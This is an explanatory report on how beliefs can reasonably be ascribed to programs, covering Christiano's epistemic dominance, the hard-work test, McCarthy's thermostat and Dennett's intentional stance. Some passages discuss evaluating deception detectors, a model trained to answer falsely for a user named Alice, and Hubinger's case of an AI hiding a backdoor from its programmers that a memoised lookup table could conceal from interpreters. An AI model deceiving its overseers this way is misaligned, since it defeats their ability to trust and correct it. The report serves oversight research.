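# Ascribing beliefs to computations: what makes an ascription reasonable, and the problem of logical omniscience

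## What it is to ascribe a belief to a computation

To ascribe a belief to a computation is to say that a program, or some process running on a computer, takes something to be true. People do this without noticing. For example, when a chess program leaves an attacked pawn where it is and moves a rook on the other side of the board, an onlooker may say that the program believes the pawn is lost. This explains the move and leads an opponent to expect that the program will make no more moves to defend the pawn. But the onlooker may be wrong, because the move also fits other explanations. The program's search may have found an attack worth more than a pawn, or it may have stopped too early to detect any threat to the pawn.

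Programmers talk this way too. In *Inexplicit Information*, Robert Cummins (1986) recalls the designer of a chess program complaining about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This ascription helped predict the rival's play, since one could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any of its levels of explicit representation, meant "I should get my queen out early".

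Some such statements are better founded than others, and the difference matters when we ask whether a system is lying, because a false sentence can come from ignorance as easily as from deceit. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked what it would take to show that a detector of strategic deception works, where strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label honest or deceptive, and the labels rest on claims about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues argue that such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models the facts may not settle them. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the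 user's name is Alice. Its answers to Alice are false, but they think it more likely that the model is producing a trained response than that it is trying to make Alice believe anything. Labels are also uncertain when a prompt seems to induce a model to lie, because the prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case the false statement is honest.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also object that the field has lacked a systematic way to test whether concepts like belief apply to language models. Yet people cite the models' beliefs when explaining them to users, and define harmful behaviour by the intent behind it.

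### Beliefs, credences and procedures

In this report, a *computation* is any program or running process, from a routine that sorts a list of numbers to a trained neural network. It need not have anything like a mind. One can say, loosely, that a sorting routine believes 5 is less than 6. This sounds silly mainly because anyone can read the routine's code and see everything it does, so ascribing a belief to it adds nothing.

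In standard philosophical usage, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be the case or regard it as true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time, as most adults believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. David Chalmers applies this idea to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On his account, a belief that is not currently in use, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be stored in the network's weights, the numbers set by training. A currently active judgement would appear in the activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input.

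Beliefs also come in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so that someone with credence 0.25 in rain today gives it one chance in four. Chess programs suit this notion rather well. Chalmers imagines a log of everything a system believes and wants, and one of his sample entries records a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins. A single piece of notation covers credences and numerical guesses together. Let X be a quantity that equals 1 if the pawn falls and 0 if it survives, and let p be the credence that it falls. The expected value of X is then

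E[X] = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A table of expected values can therefore hold both a system's credences in yes-or-no statements and its best guesses about quantities, such as how many moves the game will last.

Chalmers answers the objection that only a thing with a mind can have beliefs by allowing for generalised attitudes, which people who work on AI already describe in less loaded terms, as models, goals and probabilities. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. We can therefore ascribe generalised attitudes to AI systems without first deciding whether they have minds. But if a thermostat has such attitudes, very few systems lack them, so the standard for a good ascription must depend on something other than what kind of thing the system is.

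An *ascription procedure* is a rule that takes a computation (its code, its states or its behaviour) and returns a set of beliefs. The onlooker at the chessboard used a crude one. Chalmers traces his project to an older version of the same problem in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from the physical facts about him alone. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts and any relevant facts about the environment. For a neural network he lists its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history.

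Someone ascribing a belief to a system can use four kinds of evidence. The first is the system's answers, such as the evaluation of a position that many chess programs will print on request. The second is its choices, though inferring a belief from a move requires an assumption about what the program is trying to achieve. The third is its internal states, which a researcher can inspect, and can alter to see what changes as a result. The fourth is its training history, because on some theories an internal state represents whatever it reliably correlated with during training.

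Lewis admitted that his interpreter's task was not a real-life one, since nobody knows Karl's brain well enough. Chalmers points out that researchers can have near-complete knowledge of an AI system's algorithm. They can copy the system, rerun it and check what it would have done. This makes their task easier than interpreting Karl, but they can know every number in a network and still be far from knowing what the numbers mean.

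### Christiano's question

The question took its present form in 2019. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped found OpenAI's safety team, was working on schemes in which people supervise a powerful AI system with help from other AI systems. One was debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. Another was iterated amplification, in which people with AI assistants split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. Both schemes have the same weakness: the supervised system may know something its supervisor does not. Suppose a system that is supposed to write original stories copies one from an obscure book. The supervisor cannot search every book, so it sees a good story and rewards it. A supervisor that knew everything the writing system knew would catch the copying.

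Christiano wanted a question-answering system A that is better informed than any simpler computation C. To compare the two, he needed a set of beliefs for each. He could simply ask A what it believes, though he granted that this is not a general method, since it would fail on a native Spanish speaker or on anyone answering dishonestly. He may not be able to ask C at all, because C could be any program, perhaps one that takes in numbers and returns numbers.

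He sketched four ways to ascribe beliefs to C. The first is to put questions to C in some encoding, and either read the answers as its beliefs or work out what beliefs would explain them. The second is to treat C as having a goal and look for beliefs that would make its choices sensible. A run of chess moves might show that C believes black wins a certain line, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained). The third is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. If C returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, then C "knows" that 113327 is prime. The fourth is to ascribe beliefs to C under a single condition, or to a single part of C. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and in English would then have two sets of beliefs.

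Christiano did not expect anyone to run these procedures efficiently on a real program. He used them to define what A would have to match. He declined to say which procedure finds the true beliefs, because he thought different procedures would ascribe different beliefs even to a particular human being, and he did not want to claim that there is a unique answer to what a person "really" believes. Instead, he required A to be better informed than C under every reasonable procedure. (His measure of "better informed", epistemic dominance, is roughly that an observer would defer to A whatever the observer learned about A and C.) Suppose one person interprets a chess program as trying to win, and infers beliefs about the game, while another interprets it as trying to pass for human, and infers beliefs about what humans would play. A has to be better informed than the program under both interpretations.

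Some grounds for this refusal have nothing to do with supervising AI. Smith and colleagues describe someone who gets to the office, finds that their keycard is missing and says it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, and it is not obvious that some deeper fact determines which one is correct.

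Still, accepting every reasonable ascription suits Christiano's purpose better than it suits most others. If A has to outdo all of them, a few odd ones do little harm, and he expected the crazier beliefs to be easier to compete with. But an investigator who wants to know whether a model lied on a particular occasion gets no verdict if one reasonable procedure implies that the model believed its own statement and another implies that it did not. Both projects also depend heavily on the word "reasonable", which Christiano called the biggest source of informality in his proposal. He relied on his list of examples and an intuition that the hard work should not happen in the ascription itself.

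### Shimi's three conditions

Adam Shimi, who later explained Christiano's proposal for other researchers, tried to clarify what "reasonable" means. He drew on literary criticism, where Umberto Eco had argued that there may be no rules for finding the best interpretation of a text, but there is at least a rule for spotting bad ones, because the text can contradict them. Similarly, Shimi thought ascribed beliefs should not contradict the computation, should explain it, and should be no stronger than it justifies.

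If the chess program's next move brings a knight back to guard the pawn, the first condition counts against the claim that it believed the pawn lost. The claim that the program believes bishops move diagonally would be consistent with its play but would not explain the rook move. And if the program searches eight moves ahead, the claim that it believes White will win in exactly 31 moves is far stronger than its search could support.

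The first condition constrains ascriptions the most, because an observer can often check it against the record of what the program did. The other two call for judgement. Explanations are better or worse by degrees, and Shimi supplied no measure of how much belief a computation justifies. He said the conditions were an intuition, not a definition. He also warned against reading "reasonable" as "common-sense", since an ascription can be reasonable even if no human would have thought of it.

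Shimi gave examples of both reasonable and unreasonable ascriptions. He counted as reasonable the "intuitional stance", by which he must have meant the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He also counted neural circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers have identified as carrying out a particular step of its computation. His unreasonable example was ascribing to a system, as beliefs, all the consequences of the facts it knows. He did not argue for any of these verdicts, and the first and last are in tension. A perfectly rational agent would presumably believe whatever follows from its beliefs, so anyone who takes the intentional stance literally enough will make the ascription that Shimi rules out.

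An agent is *logically omniscient* if it believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. No person is like this. Someone starting a sudoku knows the rules and can see the printed digits, which together entail the entire solution if the puzzle is properly made. She does not yet believe that there is a 7 in the bottom corner, though she may after twenty minutes of work. If we ascribed to her every consequence of what she believes, we would wrongly predict that she fills in the grid as fast as she can write.

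*Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, opens with an example in which two artificial agents are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first reasons that the second must then know whether White has a forced win from the opening position, and the second agrees on reflection. They conclude that there is no reason to play. The rules do determine whether White has a forced win, but neither agent could search the entire tree of possible games to find out, and neither could the fastest computers foreseeable when the paper appeared.

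A ban on ascribing any consequences of a system's beliefs would go too far the other way. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, at least in the dispositional sense, which would give it infinitely many beliefs. This seems harmless, because getting from "the pawn is lost" to "the pawn is lost or the rook is" takes almost no work. Finding out whether White has a forced win would take an enormous amount, and someone who credits a chess program with the answer because it knows the rules is crediting it with the result of a search it never ran.

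## An ascription must not supply the answer itself

An ascription procedure needs an interpreter, either a person or another program, and a capable interpreter can reach true conclusions while looking at almost anything. If the interpreter works out an answer alone and then credits a program with it, the answer may be correct, but the program did not help produce it. Christiano's intuition is therefore that a reasonable ascription should not do the "hard work". A small example helps make this intuition more precise and shows where it fails.

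### Two programs and a prime number

The number 113327 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no greater than its square root, and the square root of 113327 is a little over 336. So dividing 113327 by each of the 67 primes up to 336, and getting a remainder every time, proves that it is prime. Program A runs this test on any number we give it. It outputs 1 if every division leaves a remainder and 0 as soon as one does not. Program B is a single line of code that outputs 1 for any number.

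Given 113327, both programs output 1. One interpreter looks at A's output and says that A believes 113327 is prime. A second interpreter says the same of B. When we ask her how she knows, she says that she tried the 67 primes up to the number's square root, found that none divides it, and concluded that B's 1 must mean "prime". We then give B the number 113321, which is 13 × 23 × 379, and it outputs 1 again. She finds that 13 divides the number and says that this time the 1 means "not prime". Because she works out the answer herself before interpreting the output, she will never make a mistake, however many numbers we try.

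We can tell whether the interpreter is supplying the answer herself by comparing how much work she does with and without the program. Let S be the work she must do to answer the question alone, and R the work she must do to answer it by reading the program. For A, S is 67 divisions and R is a glance at the output. For B, S is again 67 divisions, but R is 67 divisions plus a glance, so she would do slightly less work without B. The hard-work test requires R to be much smaller than S. The 67 divisions that A carries out do not count towards R, because they are the work we are crediting A with.

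### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers have debated a more extreme case for decades. Hilary Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements (that is, runs) every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for passing from one state to the next. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor Wordstar. Both were attacking the idea that to have a mind is to run the right program. Their arguments also apply to beliefs, because if a rock runs every program, it runs program A and would have whatever beliefs we ascribe to A.

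Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, "on" and "off". If we define "on" for the rock as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "off" as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes on, off, on, off, on, off, on, as the machine would. The same method works for a more complicated machine, but the interpreter must first work out the machine's sequence of states to know which label to give the rock at each minute.

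Chalmers objected that this reproduces only a single run of the machine. A system that implements a program would also have moved to the right next state if it had been in some other state or received some other input. Nothing guarantees this for the rock, which might have drifted into a state that has no label if its surroundings had been slightly different. Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. A trace would be a weak basis for ascribing beliefs about primes, because we can't tell from a trace of program A's run on 113327 what the same system would do with 113321.

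But Chalmers found that his first repair still counted too many systems as implementing a given computation. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, while another tests at length whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a memory that records every input to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second. Chalmers called this result counterintuitive. It arises because the memory contains the number, and the number determines whether it is prime, so an interpreter can work out which state the prime tester would have reached and label each record with it.

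To fix this, he described a program's state as having many separate parts. Each part has to correspond to a different region of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another in the right way for every combination of their states. A system can still meet these conditions merely by having every part keep a copy of everything that has happened to all the others. But with three parts, such a system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admitted that false implementations of this kind remain logically possible, but no system we could build or find would be one.

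This does much to settle which programs a physical system runs. But it doesn't rule out the interpreter's reading of program B, because she can agree that B does no divisions and still insist that its output means "prime". To rule out her reading, we need a condition on the interpretation itself. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) supplies one. Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem, and how these grow with the size of the problem.

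Aaronson's version of the rock is a waterfall. Suppose it has many possible starting states, each of which leads to a different final state. We can label the starting states as chess positions and the final states as good moves, and say that the waterfall plays chess. But to use it in an actual game, someone would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state, and then translate the final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any program able to do this translation would be solving the chess problem itself. He conjectures, but does not prove, that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not and that needs similar time and memory. Program B requires no such conjecture, because its output never changes and the interpreter can drop it without affecting her answers.

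Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when defining the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They often compare two problems by means of a *reduction*, a way of solving one problem using a ready-made solver for the other. But if the reduction may itself take polynomial time, every one of these problems reduces to every other, because the reduction can solve the problem without using the solver. The definition became useful only when they restricted reductions to much weaker means, such as a working memory that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson applies this lesson to philosophy, arguing that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if we can show the equivalence with means too weak to solve either problem.

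This suggests another way to run the hard-work test. Instead of adding up the interpreter's costs afterwards, we can choose an interpreter who could not have answered alone. Someone whom we allow only ten divisions can still read program A, but she cannot "find" in program B that 113327 is prime. (Researchers who train probes, small models that read information out of a neural network, face the same choice, since a powerful enough probe may compute the answer instead of reading it.)

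The restriction must also cover how the interpreter writes her questions. As Aaronson notes, finding a number's prime factors is trivial if the number is already written as a product of its prime factors. An interpreter might mark every prime with a star before giving it to a program that only checks for stars. The program would look to her like an excellent prime tester, and she would need no work to read its output.

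### Why a cheap reading can still be empty

An ascription can take little work to read and still be unreasonable. Suppose we read program B at face value, so that its 1 always means "prime". R is then a glance, while S is 67 divisions, so B passes the test even though most of the beliefs this reading ascribes to it are false.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's proposal for a newsletter on AI alignment, gave an example of an ascription that does the hard work itself. A program answers "yes" to every question. Someone asks it whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true (the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), and because it answers "yes", ascribes to it a belief in the theorem. Shah called this ascription unreasonable. Reading the "yes" takes no effort, so the hard work is presumably in choosing the question. The program would also have said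 "yes" if asked whether the theorem is false, so an interpreter who reports only the first answer is relying on the mathematicians who proved the theorem.

Christiano was more lenient. When readers asked him whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, he replied that an ascription procedure may ascribe any fixed beliefs, even beliefs about which operations please God. He thought this was harmless because such beliefs would not make the program harder to dominate, in the sense of *epistemic dominance*.

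His definition of dominance compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of an observer. The first set dominates the second, for that observer, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every X and every Φ of the following kinds.

- X is any bounded quantity, meaning one that stays within fixed limits. Here it will be 1 if a certain number is prime and 0 if it is not.
- E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of beliefs, each in the form of a table of expected values. E₁ belongs to the question-answering system that is supposed to be better informed, and E₂ is what some procedure ascribes to a computation.
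- E, without a number, stands for the observer's own expectations, and the vertical bar means "given that".
- Φ is any "nice" property of the two tables that the observer might learn about. Roughly, it must be simple to state, and whenever it holds, a limited number of entries, read to limited precision, must be enough to confirm it. An example is that E₁[X] is close to 0.3 and E₂[X] is close to 1.

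The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the value the observer then expects to find in the first table. If the two sides are always equal, the observer defers to the first set of beliefs no matter what the observer learns about the two sets, so the second set contains nothing useful that the first lacks.

To see how this works for the two programs, suppose that someone picks a number at random from those near 113327 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 32 in 100 such numbers are prime. (Around 113327 roughly one number in 11.6 is prime, and removing the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 8 numbers in every 30, so the share rises to 30/8 × 1/11.6.) The question-answering system has checked for these three factors and nothing else, so its credence that the number is prime is 0.32. The observer knows all this, and knows how both programs work, but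 has not tested the number. Both programs output 1, which we read as "prime", so E₂[X] is 1 in either case. The observer's estimates are then:

With program B: E[X | E₁[X] ≈ 0.32, E₂[X] ≈ 1] ≈ 0.32, which matches E₁[X].

With program A: E[X | E₁[X] ≈ 0.32, E₂[X] ≈ 1] ≈ 1, which does not.

B would have output 1 whether or not the number was prime, so the observer learns nothing and keeps trusting the system. A outputs 1 only for primes, so the observer drops the system's estimate and believes A. The system therefore fails to dominate A. To dominate it, the system would have to determine for itself whether the number is prime. Christiano meant this when he said that a computation is hard to dominate only because it can do actual work that causes its beliefs to be accurate.

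The interpreter who does her own divisions reads B as believing that a number is prime exactly when it is, so an observer who learned of this "belief" would again jump from 0.32 to 1. The question-answering system would then have to know everything she knows in order to dominate a single line of code. If such readings counted as reasonable, no system could meet Christiano's standard, because a sufficiently learned interpreter could ascribe knowledge of all mathematics to a rock. He could therefore allow arbitrary fixed beliefs, but not beliefs that the interpreter fits to the facts.

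The same reasoning explains why the always-yes program does no harm. An observer who is unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem learns nothing from its "yes". If the observer already knows the theorem, the question-answering system must know it too, with or without the program. (Christiano conceded that dominance has this awkward feature. When Wei Dai, a commenter on his proposal, asked about a random number that the observer has just thought up, Christiano agreed that the system would need to know it.) Shah made a similar point with two programs that give opposite answers on whether P = NP, that is, whether we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check. One program must have a true belief about this open problem, but we have no reason to trust either.

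Christiano's lenient verdict on the always-yes program therefore suits his own purpose, but explaining what a program does, or telling whether it is lying, requires Shah's stricter one. Ascribing to the program a belief in Fermat's Last Theorem does not explain its "yes", because it would also output "yes" for the theorem's negation. For these purposes, the output must vary with the fact as well as be easy to read. Only program A's output varies in this way, though defining "would have been different" for a mathematical fact raises further problems.

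### Stored answers

Many programs give the right answer because someone stored it in them. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's replies make sense, and record the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. It does the same with each later remark. Block estimated that there would be around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, but his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. He concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it showed was that of its programmers.

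Suppose that a judge asks this machine, whose programmers were careful, whether 113327 is prime, and it replies that it is. Reading the reply takes only a glance, and the machine would have replied differently about 113321. An observer who knew how carefully the programmers had worked would also trust the reply over a credence of 0.32. The machine therefore passes every test so far, and it seems reasonable to ascribe to it the belief that 113327 is prime. This need not contradict Block, who was asking whether the machine had thought or reason, since having a particular stored belief may require much less.

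Block's remark about the programmers raises the question of whose work the interpreter is reading. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who admires this man's chess is admiring the grandmasters'. But Block does not think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If they built in general methods of learning and problem solving, its results would be its own. Programs about primes differ in the same way. The author of program A need not know whether 113327 is prime, whereas the author of a table of primes has to find out before putting the answer in the table.

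An observer may not be able to tell from a program's code how much to trust a stored answer. Two programmers could each write the single line "for 113327, output 1", one after tossing a coin and the other after doing the 67 divisions. The programs are identical, but an observer who knows their histories should trust only the second. Christiano allowed for this in his definition, noting that an observer's trust in a set of beliefs depends on the description of the process that produced them. The observer might trust a result that came from hard work and distrust the same result when it was a lucky guess.

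Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, showed why this matters for deception. Suppose an AI system searches for ways to mislead its programmers. An interpreter who examined its internal workings could ascribe to it beliefs that it does not state, such as that the computer it has designed contains a hidden backdoor. A lookup table that stored the system's output for every input (a *memoised* version of the system) would take the same deceptive actions, but it would contain no search for the interpreter to find. Someone who ascribed beliefs only on the basis of internal reasoning would conclude that the table hides nothing. Hubinger thought something similar could happen through distillation, in which developers train one system to reproduce the outputs of another, though he did not expect real systems to be enormous tables.

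The hard-work test gives an awkward result here. If the interpreter has only the table, she can read its answer that the design is safe, but to discover that this is a lie she has to find the backdoor herself, which is roughly the work that the original system did. Her ascription therefore fails. If she also has a record of the original system's reasoning, she can find the belief there with a small fraction of that work. This supports the remedy Hubinger and Christiano favoured of ascribing beliefs to the whole process that produced a system, including its training, and not only to the finished product. Hubinger added that this would be difficult in practice, because even if researchers could make everything inside a trained network transparent, they might still miss the relevant beliefs unless they could do the same for the training.

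Counting the training process can also credit a system with too much. The system may no longer have access to what the process worked out, just as a person can keep a habit after forgetting the reason for it. An overseer who wants to catch every deceptive action should count the whole process, since bad outputs do the same damage whether the system or its training produced the reasoning behind them. But if we want to know whether the table is lying now, it seems wrong to say that it believes there is a backdoor when only a system that no longer exists ever represented the backdoor.

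The size of a program also gives some evidence about where the work took place. A table that uses one bit per number to record which six-digit numbers are prime has 900,000 entries and takes up about 110 kilobytes. A short series of correct answers about such numbers therefore can't distinguish it from program A. A similar table for 100-digit numbers would need 9 × 10⁹⁹ entries and could not fit in the observable universe, so a compact program that answers correctly across that range must be working the answers out. Aaronson reports that critics of Searle made this argument about conversation. They said that to explain how a small, efficient program could talk like a person, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found the argument extremely interesting, but was reluctant to rest a theory of consciousness on it. For beliefs we need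 only the weaker claim that a program too small to store its answers must get them some other way.

### Finding an interpretation and using it

The effort considered so far is that of reading a program once the interpreter knows how to read it. Learning how may take far more. Aaronson mentions fully homomorphic encryption, a method first announced in 2009, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The output looks like gibberish to the person who ran the calculation, but anyone with the key can read it. Suppose program A ran in this way. An interpreter with the key could read off whether a large number is prime, but an interpreter without it would have to break the encryption, which should be far harder than testing the number herself.

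It seems right to say that the encrypted program has worked out whether the number is prime, and so to ignore the work of finding the key. Christiano's procedures also support this view, since nobody has to be able to run them efficiently. But if the work of finding an interpretation never counts, the interpreter of program B can again supply the answers herself. She can spend a year listing the 78,498 primes below a million and call the list her code for interpreting B's output. After that, each reading takes her only as long as looking up a number.

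We can tell the list from the key by deleting the program. The key is useless without the encrypted program, but the list works just as well without program B. The key is also short and works for numbers nobody had thought of when they made it, whereas the list stops at a million. So an interpretation can be reasonable even if it is hard to find, as long as it is a way of reading the program and not a store of answers.

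The work of finding an interpretation still matters to anyone who wants to use an ascription. Let F be that work, and suppose the interpreter asks N questions. Reading the answers from the program takes F + N × R, where R is the work of reading one answer. Answering the questions alone takes N × S, where S is the work of answering one. The search therefore saves work overall once N is greater than F / (S − R). If F is 6,600 divisions, S is 67 and R is about as much work as one division, the two methods take the same work at 100 questions, and the search saves work after that.

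Christiano discussed a case in which a translation takes substantial work both to find and to use. Suppose that a program predicts events in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in it. We might want to say that the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob, but it contains only the positions and movements of atoms. To interpret it, we need what he called a *bridging hypothesis*, a proposed translation between the states of the simulation and statements about people. Using the translation takes some work, since the interpreter has to recognise a person in a mass of atoms, but presumably much less than predicting how the atoms will move. Christiano hoped that finding the translation would not be much harder than the search that had produced the simulation. He admitted that the vagueness of "reasonable" was a problem in this case, and simply assumed that some reasonable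 procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program.

The amounts of work R and S are harder to pin down than the example of 113327 suggests. A mathematician who happens to remember that 113327 is prime can answer the question without any work, so for her S is zero and program A fails the test, although nothing about A has changed. The natural repair is to measure the work over a large family of questions, such as whether each number of a certain length is prime, since nobody remembers all of those answers. But one question belongs to many families. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite (that is, not prime). This is hard as a question about large numbers in general but very easy as one about large numbers that end in 0, and someone who notices the final zero doesn't need a program. The test also doesn't specify how much smaller R must be than S, or which methods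 the interpreter may use when she works alone. Trial division is hopeless for very long numbers, but there are much faster ways to test whether a number is prime, and an interpreter who knows one of them gains far less from reading program A.

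## The intentional stance: beliefs that make behaviour rational

An interpreter can use the hard-work test to reject an empty ascription, but not to find a good one. Interpreters usually find one by assuming that a system has a goal, watching what it does, and asking what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. The onlooker who decided that the chess program had given up on its pawn reasoned this way. Some philosophers go further and hold that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way that this kind of explanation fits well.

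### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

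An ascription can be useful without being clearly legitimate. The remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" helped people beat it. But McCarthy thought that the beliefs of the chess programs of his day were almost always about particular positions rather than chess in general, and that this explained many of the programs' weaknesses.

McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program is useful even when we can read its code, because reading the code is often the slow way to find things out. We may not be able to observe the program's current state, and simulating it could be a billion times too slow. His example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run someone's job, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota, or that he doesn't want to run anything. A technician can often test such guesses while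 knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

McCarthy's most famous example was a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or any belief that it has beliefs. He also did not think that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

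This is what he meant by ascribing conservatively. He was willing to ascribe beliefs to many kinds of machines but was strict about which beliefs each one had. He admitted that we learn little by ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat, because we understand how it works without them. We learn more by ascribing beliefs to thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit all of them even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

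To state his standard more exactly, McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B is a short table that pairs each state with a belief. He doubted that any single formula could define B for every machine, so he proposed criteria for judging a candidate B instead. A good one should meet these conditions as far as possible:

- The machine believes the sufficiently obvious consequences of its other beliefs.
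- Its beliefs are as consistent as possible, and change for good reason, such as a new observation, a message or an inference.
- It does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- It believes what it asserts, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- It has as few beliefs as will account for its behaviour and its internal changes.

The last condition keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones, which neither change nor do anything. When several candidates were reasonably good, McCarthy counted the machine as believing p only if it believed p under all of them. Christiano instead counted every reasonable candidate, including those that conflict with each other.

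If a thermostat turned on the heat because it believed the room was too cold, then it would presumably have acted differently had it believed something else. But it is unclear what this claim means, because we may be unable to change one belief without changing anything else. McCarthy's solution was to define such claims relative to an *approximate theory*, a simplified description whose quantities we can vary one at a time. Suppose a theory contains the law u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then within the theory it is true that u would have been 5 had x been 2. If changing x in the real world would also have changed y, that is an objection to the theory, but the reasoning within it is still valid.

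McCarthy compared this to two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil should have bent his knees, and the other says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he should have bent his knees. They can settle this because they share a theory of skiing, and they don't need to work out everything else that would have been different if he had bent them. McCarthy also warned that a useful concept may seem to disappear if we look too closely, and belief may be such a concept. For example, a physicist who studies the metal strip inside a thermostat will find that it bends, and may see no reason to mention beliefs.

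### Three stances and a real pattern

Dennett had published similar views in 1971. He distinguished three attitudes that we can take towards a system when we want to predict it, which McCarthy later explained for general readers in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). In the *physical stance*, we work from what the system is made of and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits, though to repair it they would have to return to the physical stance. In the *intentional stance*, we work out what the system would do if it were a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals. (For variety, Dennett added an astrological stance, in which we predict people from the stars at their birth. It is a distinct method, but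 it doesn't work.)

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). To take the stance, he thought, we first ask what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. He saw that this might make the lectern he was speaking from a believer, since we could predict its behaviour by supposing that it wanted to stay where it was and believed that keeping still was the best way to do so. He answered that taking the stance towards the lectern gives us no predictions we didn't already have.

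List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, raises a common worry about this account. If a system is an agent whenever an interpreter finds it useful to predict it by treating it as one, then agency seems to depend largely on the interpreter. One interpreter may need the intentional stance to predict a program that another understands from its code.

Dennett took up this worry in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the short description contains some errors. His main illustration was the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about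 gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without calculating the state of each cell, so by Dennett's criterion gliders are real, even though they don't appear in the rules.

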